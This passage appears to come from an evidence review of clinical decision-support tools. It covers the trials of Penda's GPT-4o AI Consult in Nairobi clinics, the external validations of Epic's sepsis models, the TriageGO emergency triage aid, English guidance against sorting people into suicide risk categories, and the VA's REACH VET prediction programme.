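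Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. GPT-4o produced several red warnings about the heart and lungs, but the patient's clinician was in the comparison group and could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Red warnings recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether anyone had acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

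Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings. That is plausible, but neither case shows a clinician reading a warning and dismissing it. Nearly half of all visits produced a red warning at first, so a red warning in the record of a patient who died is weaker evidence than it seems. The match between the recommended actions and the danger is stronger evidence. The first death also shows a drawback of silent testing, since a correct warning can be logged without anyone acting on it.

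The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases it failed to suggest a safer option, including one that involved a drug that should not be taken in early pregnancy.

A larger review of the earlier version was less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they did not accept everything the model wrote, but harmful advice still appeared in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases. In 118 visits, the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been present in the officer's first version.

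Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from the same version had found none unsafe. If 7.8% had been harmful, the audit should have found about eight, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began four days after the 2025 study ended and had patients' outcomes as its main measure. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Nobody coached officers to follow AI Consult's advice or rewarded them for doing so.

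The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so adjustment reversed the direction of the result.

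This can happen because the groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Clinics can differ in how often treatment fails, because they serve different people. Two invented clinics show the effect:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
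| Clinic where failure is rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model compares patients within clinics and also adjusts for differences between individual officers. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation, although each estimate was very imprecise. The researchers used this kind of model for all their main comparisons, so they did not add the adjustment to improve a disappointing result.

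The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is inconclusive. The interval includes 45% lower odds of failure and 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one. The result also doesn't show that the tool has no effect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds. In the raw counts, the AI group had eight more failures.

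Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it were admitted to hospital or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The trial's abstract calls the tool "safe", but its discussion says that the trial was too small to detect rare harms or to show that the two groups were equally safe.

### The review of 1,000 red warnings

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial, together with what the officer did about each one.

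| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the officer's decision about the advice justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was therefore sound, and about 4% was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If 40% of Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits produced one red warning each, about 17 warnings a day would contain such advice.

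Bad advice explains little of the officers' reluctance. They rejected 232 warnings outright, but the panel found fault with only 42. The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, so at least 484 of those decisions involved advice the officer had followed at least in part. Officers probably often made the easy change and left out the important one.

The panel worked from records, so it may have missed reasons that an officer had not written down, such as a medicine being out of stock. Officers in the 2025 study complained of suggestions that did not suit a small clinic. One kept getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient vomited everything. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She credits a yellow warning about a baby's fast heart rate with leading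 her to a heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

### Why better notes did not bring clearly better outcomes

In a separate sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of getting a higher rating from the physicians for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve, for several possible reasons.

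Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better by themselves. The two studies' figures support this. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits in 2025, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial, so most errors had no visible consequence within two weeks.

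The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If every failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the 2025 study, the failure rate would fall only to about 1.75%, which this trial had little chance of detecting. Detecting even a fall to 1.5% would have required roughly 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The best-supported explanation is that the trial was too small, which would apply even if the tool worked well.

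Two weeks of follow-up is too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure or anaemia. But if the tool had improved long-term care, officers should have diagnosed and treated more of these conditions during the trial, and there was no sign that they did. With the tool, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed and started treatment in 17% of those cases, compared with 5.5% and 24% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Detection of malnutrition in young children was about the same in both groups. A longer trial might still have found a benefit, but these results give little reason to expect one.

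Officers fully followed only a fifth of the red warnings reviewed. The 2025 study suggests that coaching would have raised that figure, but Agweyu and colleagues deliberately left it out to test the tool under ordinary conditions. The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The two studies took place at largely the same clinics, so some officers without AI Consult in the trial had probably used it until a few days earlier and remembered what they had learned from it. Either factor would make the tool look less effective than it could be. However, outcomes did not clearly improve in the 2025 study either. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance, and fewer than two in five patients responded.

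Both studies used GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable. They would probably catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green and give advice that fits the clinic better. Improving the red warnings would help less, because the panel already approved 92% of them and officers still did not follow much of the advice.

Officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into the record, so a good written treatment plan may sometimes reflect GPT-4o's wording more than a change in the patient's care. Prescribing for fever hardly changed. In the relevant sample, 76% of feverish patients got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it.

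Patients' reports can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whom doctors judged to have received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Someone who goes home without an unnecessary antibiotic may feel untreated and try another clinic. If a study counts such visits as a bad outcome, the correct decision not to prescribe would look like a mistake.

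The tool did change some of what officers prescribed. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while running the model cost about 4 cents. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system, and the researchers estimated the saving in an analysis they added after the trial.

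## Hospital tools: sepsis alerts and emergency department triage

Unlike AI Consult, which depends on what a clinician writes during a visit, hospital tools can often run with no extra typing, because the electronic record already holds the patient's pulse, blood tests and medicines. The Epic Sepsis Model uses that record to calculate the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and interrupts clinicians when the risk is high. A triage aid at three emergency departments in Connecticut's Yale New Haven Health System uses some of the same data, but it suggests an urgency level to a nurse who has to choose one anyway. The original sepsis model missed most cases when outside researchers checked it. The triage aid has a better reputation, though researchers have judged it partly on different measures.

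### How the sepsis model produces an alert

More than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*). Early treatment helps, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018 after developing it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout the stay. One input, whether the patient was on antibiotics, later proved very important.

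Each hospital decides which score triggers an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

### The 2021 evaluation

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis (843 stays), which is its sensitivity. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

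Doctors already knew about most of the sepsis cases the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, so about one in 38 of those stays involved a patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

Epic objected to the threshold in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that a score of 6 suited a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", but that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

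A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than a third of the cases. No threshold could have fixed the underlying problem, which was that the score did not separate patients with sepsis from those without it well enough. This is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

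In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gives two reasons for the gap between claimed and measured accuracy. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and defined its onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thinks Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but doesn't think its analysis was wrong.

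The model's performance also depends on the patients. A 2023 comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and at those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that would most want a warning.

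### The timing problem

A sepsis score can look accurate because it reflects what the doctor already suspects. In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at noon with a fever and confusion. At 1:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. At 1:20 the model receives the antibiotic data, and the score jumps from 4 to 9. At 2:00 the test results come back and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before 2:00 would credit the model with a correct warning 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

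Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores like that one. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the results three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

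| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in a news release that some of the data Epic's sepsis model uses probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

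The last row probably overstates the effect. Less is known about any patient early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also got worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.60 to 0.51. The method was also harsh, because Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A patient without sepsis could have days of scores to take the highest from, while a patient with sepsis might have only a few hours' worth, and this alone can push an AUROC below 0.5. I would put more weight on the comparison between the two models. The AUROC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and 0.09 for the simple one, so reliance on clinicians' orders explains some of Epic's drop, and the shortage of early data explains a good part of the rest.

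Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model and published good results. A randomised study in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, discussed in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, gives this some support. It found that patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts. An alert that comes after the doctor first suspects sepsis can still help if it gets a pharmacist to send the drug faster. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so the benefit may depend on who receives the alert and what they do next.

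A before-and-after study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one health system introduced an alert based on the original model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that the study had a high potential for bias, because it used billing codes and the alert may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die. If doctors also diagnose 50 milder cases, and one of those patients dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert saved nobody.

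### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. The formula also changed to a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.

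Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 evaluation, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

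| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

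The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The timing problem also shrank. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

The thresholds show why a hospital can't use another hospital's settings. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

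The last row of the table makes the results less impressive. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of them were probably among the sickest on arrival, and doctors may have recognized them without an alert. But hospitals that buy the tool should know that it gives no usable warning for these patients.

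False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient for a set period, for example eight hours. This reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Live alerts may have made the model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version replaced the old.

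Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area. It achieved a similar AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Using only scores from before cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but using only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC to 0.75. Doctors often order lactate as their first test for sepsis, so this version's performance may also depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

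The score is also easy to misread as a percentage because it runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%, so a nurse who took a very high score as near-certain sepsis would be wrong at least half the time.

Accuracy also varied with the definition of sepsis. The silent test included 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, and 2,366 under the one the US government uses to judge hospitals. The AUROC was higher for the government's definition (0.94), but the positive predictive value was lower (7%), mainly because there were fewer cases.

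Even a model that predicts Sepsis-3 perfectly might warn clinicians too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes drawn from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may prescribe sooner in a survey than on a ward, but the median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before onset, about half the lead time those surveyed would have wanted.

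Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new one.

### Rival systems

According to Wong and colleagues, three systems from university hospitals have higher reported accuracy than Epic's revised model: COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego; the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS); and Sepsis Watch. The ranking is uncertain because each team tested its system on different patients and, as the Boston results show, a change of definition alone can change the AUROC by 0.09.

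Studies of patient outcomes are more useful, and COMPOSER, which checks more than 150 items in the record, has one. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports that in a study of more than 6,200 patients with sepsis, hospital deaths were 17% lower, in relative terms, with the system in use. A digital alert in north-west London that drew on live hospital records had a similar result. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that hospital deaths fell by 14% among patients the alert flagged, and that those patients were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour.

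These results make it plausible that a sepsis alert can save lives. Neither shows how much of the benefit came from the algorithm, because hospitals that introduce an alert usually also train staff and reorganise care around it, as Penda did in Nairobi. A hospital that only installs the software can't assume it will get the same benefit.

Doctors learned to ignore the original Epic alerts, and some hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. The article also reports that Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins University, announced in 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis tool.

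### A suggested level at the triage desk

Nurses in most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) notes that the index relies heavily on the nurse's intuition. Very abnormal vital signs point to level 1 or 2, but the choice between 3, 4 and 5 depends on how many tests and treatments the nurse expects the patient to need. Many patients end up at level 3, where waits tend to be long.

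TriageGO, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins, suggests a triage level to the nurse. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the main study of it in 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and uses the same data to estimate its financial effect.

The inputs are what a nurse would normally record on arrival: age, sex, how the patient got there, the main complaint, current medical problems and five vital signs. From these, a machine-learning model trained for that particular site estimates three probabilities:

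- critical illness, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge
- admission to hospital

If the probability of critical illness or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission determines whether it recommends 3, 4 or 5. The lower levels therefore now reflect the patient's likely outcome more than the expected number of tests.

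The recommendation appears within seconds on the nurse's usual screen, with a short explanation of which facts about the patient raised or lowered the estimated risk. The nurse can accept the recommended level or record a different one, and the level the nurse chooses is the one used.

### What changed in the three departments

The study compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after. The departments started using it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023.

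| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27%) | 22,721 (25%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (49%) | 36,223 (40%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (24%) | 32,300 (35%) |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The counts for levels 1 and 2 come from subtracting the other levels from the total. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. The saving is plausible, because patients at levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area and don't need a bed. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff.

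A shorter stay is good for patients only if those who moved to a lower level belonged there. Nurses placed about 12,400 more visits in levels 4 and 5 than before. Only these patients' later outcomes can show how many were under-triaged, as with the patients whom Smart Triage moved to later appointments. The flat count at levels 1 and 2 also has several possible explanations. Nurses may have stopped over-triaging some patients, they may have missed some who were seriously ill, or the patients may have been less sick.

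Other research suggests that the predictions themselves are sound. The developers reported in 2018 that an earlier version separated patients by outcome more accurately than the Emergency Severity Index did. A separate study of a different model covered nearly 50,000 visits at seven Mount Sinai hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, the AI predicted admissions well, and adding the triage nurses' predictions did not significantly improve the results. However, predicting whether a patient will be admitted does not establish how long that patient can safely wait.

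A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as staffing, the layout of the fast-track area or the mix of patients. Timing is a particular concern here because the earliest and latest launches were both in spring, so at two of the three departments the "before" period was mostly winter and the "after" period mostly summer. Flu and pneumonia are more common in winter, which could make patients look sicker and stay longer before the tool arrived. The first "before" period also fell in the winter of 2020–21, when the pandemic kept many people away from emergency departments, so some of the growth in visits may have been a return to normal. Staggered launches and statistical adjustment reduce these problems, but random assignment would have reduced them much more. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could have affected the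 results.

The researchers have substantial commercial ties to the Danaher Corporation, which owns Radiometer, the company that sells the tool. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for another Danaher company and have a right to royalties from the technology, as does Johns Hopkins. Hinson also worked on the 2025 study. Andrew Taylor, who led that study, reports research funding from a third Danaher company. Danaher also paid for the economic evaluation. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but a team without a financial stake in the product should repeat the work.

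Hospitals also have a financial interest. The economic evaluation estimates that operating margins rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A department that profits from moving patients through faster has a reason to favor a tool that assigns them to less urgent levels, which makes it more important to count missed emergencies.

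### Why the two tools differ

The main danger with the sepsis model is alert fatigue. Its alerts interrupt staff who are doing something else, so each false alarm wastes time and makes the next alert easier to ignore. Automation bias is the bigger worry with the triage aid. The aid gives its suggestion when the nurse has to choose a level anyway, and disagreeing takes only a moment. This makes the aid less disruptive, but it also makes its mistakes harder to notice. A false sepsis alarm is obvious once somebody examines the patient, whereas a patient wrongly placed at level 4 just waits, and the nurse may never learn what happened.

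The triage aid also makes its prediction only once, from facts available before a doctor has ordered anything, so it largely avoids the timing problem. The sepsis model keeps recalculating throughout the patient's stay, and each new score is another chance for a false alarm. The typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. This may partly explain why the revised model did worst at Michigan, although patients there also tended to have more complicated illnesses.

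Local training probably helped both tools. Developers built the triage aid separately for each site, while Epic sent every hospital the same sepsis formula until 2022. But the revised sepsis model's results varied a good deal between four health systems that had all tuned it, so hospitals that train a tool locally still need to check its results locally.

The tools also differ in the outcomes used to train them. Hospitals can date a death or an emergency operation fairly precisely, but experts still disagree about when sepsis begins, and the Sepsis-3 label leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The triage aid has a similar problem with admission, which is a doctor's decision and depends partly on habit, free beds and whether the patient has help at home. If a department has tended to send a certain group of patients home too readily, a model trained on its records will rate that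 group as lower risk and suggest less urgent levels for them.

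## Suicide risk categories and why English guidance advises against them

Official guidance for mental health care in England tells clinicians not to sort people by suicide risk.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for health and care in England. *Self-harm* (NG225, 2022) covers the care of people who have harmed themselves. It tells staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Nor should they use an overall rating of low, medium or high risk for either purpose. Staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe, now and in the longer term. Professionals must take NICE guidelines fully into account, but following them is not mandatory.

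NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in 2025, applies to all mental health practitioners in England and to patients of all ages. It calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable" and tells organisations to move their electronic records away from them. Software that makes a clinician choose low, medium or high before closing a record would conflict with this guidance.

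Staff still have to judge urgency. Under the NICE guideline, emergency department staff should establish as soon as possible how severe the injury is, how distressed the person is and whether there is immediate concern about their safety. NHS England suggests that practitioners tell colleagues something like "I'm very concerned about their safety today", which conveys urgency without predicting what the person will do over the next year.

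### Why many deaths occur in the low-risk group

Suicide is rare even among people at raised risk. About 2% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm die by suicide within a year, according to earlier research cited by Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Their review combined the results of machine-learning models that predict these events. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models' average sensitivity for suicide was 45% and their specificity was 95%. Applied to 10,000 people leaving hospital after self-harm, those figures give:

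| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|
| People | 580 | 9,420 |
| Die by suicide within a year | 90 | 110 |
| Do not | 490 | 9,310 |
| Share who die by suicide | 15.5% | 1.2% |

People labelled high risk are about 13 times as likely to die by suicide as those labelled low risk, but five in six of them do not die by suicide. More than half of the suicides occur in the low-risk group because it is much larger. Where suicide is rarer, the same accuracy would mean that a smaller share of those labelled high risk die by suicide, about 4% in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital and about 0.1% in the general population.

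NHS England reports that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated low or no risk at their last contact. It takes this as proof that risk categories don't work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a fairly informative tool would put many of the deaths in the low-risk group, as the table shows. But the figure does show that a service that helped only the high-risk group would miss most of the people who die.

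### Whether machine learning changes this

A 2018 report by NCISH, the UK's national inquiry into suicide and safety in mental health, cites a pooled estimate that five of every 100 people rated high risk by older scales go on to die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues estimate six of every 100 for machine learning models. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the patients and follow-up periods differed, but they give no sign that machine learning is much more accurate. Self-harm that leads to hospital treatment is more common than suicide. For this outcome, 17 of every 100 people the models rated high risk went on to have an episode, and the models missed more than half of the cases.

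The review covered 53 studies and 35 million records. Some studies reported far better results, often because of how the researchers chose their patients. In one US study of 600 children seen in emergency departments, 47% were cases of self-harm and the model's positive predictive value was 90%. If only 2% had been cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 18%.

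The review has weaknesses. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Where a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flags the top 5% of patients, which partly explains the low sensitivity. Two of the reviewers, Keith Hawton and Nav Kapur, also did much of the research behind NHS England's guidance, so the review is not an independent check on it.

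The review's search ended in April 2025, and newer models may do better. TransformEHR, one of the most recent models in the review, uses the same kind of neural network as today's chatbots. Among 126,800 US veterans treated as psychiatric inpatients, it identified 45% of suicides over 180 days, with a positive predictive value of 1.6%.

The models in the review were typically six to ten times as likely to flag someone who later self-harmed or died as someone who did not. Spittal and colleagues calculate that a model would need a ratio of at least 20 to be clinically useful, and even then only for predicting an event that happens to 16% of patients a year. At that ratio and event rate, about 79% of flags would be correct. This is a sensible standard for deciding whom to admit to hospital, but a phone call requires far less certainty.

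### How a low-risk label closes off care

NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies of risk assessment after self-harm, including any of AI tools. It found none that compared using a risk assessment with not using one. The two studies it included compared assessments by different professionals, such as nurses and psychiatrists. The guideline committee therefore relied mostly on its members' experience.

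In that experience, some services did not offer certain treatments unless staff had rated the person high risk. The committee warned that tools "may enable the withholding of care" even when their ratings are wrong. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In the example, a service that treated only the 580 people labelled high risk would turn away 110 of the 200 who later die.

A rating can also stay in the record after it is out of date. Suppose a woman feels hopeful on Monday and a nurse records "low risk". On Thursday she loses her job and asks for help, and a receptionist who sees Monday's rating books her in for next month. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. In its guidance, a bereaved parent describes an assessment that consisted of three checklist questions and rated their son low risk the day before he died.

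Staff keep using the categories partly because they believe this standardises care and protects them from blame. NHS England calls both beliefs myths. The NICE committee considered asking for more research, particularly on machine learning, but decided that new evidence was unlikely to affect practice. That decision was questionable because there was so little evidence on either side.

### What clinicians should do instead

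NICE recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment as early as possible after self-harm, without waiting for medical treatment to finish. The professional asks why the person harmed themselves, what matters to them, and what treatment or social support they need. The assessment also covers past events, current difficulties that could change, upcoming events that might be hard, and whatever helps keep the person safe.

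The professional then writes a formulation, a short account of what is going on, instead of assigning a category. NHS England's guidance gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. His formulation notes that he has not ruled out trying again. It lists what makes him less safe (alcohol, migraines and feeling like a burden) and what makes him safer (exercise, his close relationship with his brother and hopes for a new business). The next clinician can see from this what to ask about and whom to involve, which they could not see from "medium risk".

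The professional and the patient also write a safety plan together. One widely used version has six steps:

1. Recognise the warning signs of a crisis.
2. Use coping strategies that have worked before.
3. Find distraction through people, places or activities.
4. Contact friends or relatives who have agreed to help.
5. Contact professionals or a crisis line.
6. Make the person's surroundings safer.

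The plan is a form of safety-netting, but more detailed than the usual sentence or two. For instance, it includes what to do if a trusted person is unavailable. The professional reviews the plan as circumstances change.

Spittal and colleagues cite evidence that safety planning, talking therapies and brief follow-up contact reduce repeated self-harm, and that services can offer them without first sorting patients by risk. Formulation itself has less evidence behind it, because NICE found no study that compared it with a risk category. Assessing everyone fully also takes skilled staff, and services with too few of them still have to decide who waits.

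### REACH VET: a score that triggers extra contact

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide prediction model called REACH VET throughout its health system since 2017. Every month, the model calculates each patient's risk from their electronic record and flags the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each facility. The original version used 61 items, such as recent suicide attempts, diagnoses, medicines and emergency visits.

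A coordinator passes the flagged names to the veterans' clinicians, who review each person's care and get in touch. The calls have no script, but the clinician typically explains that the veteran may be at raised risk and asks what help they would like, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, reports that by September 2021 staff tried to contact 99% of flagged veterans and reached 89% of those they tried.

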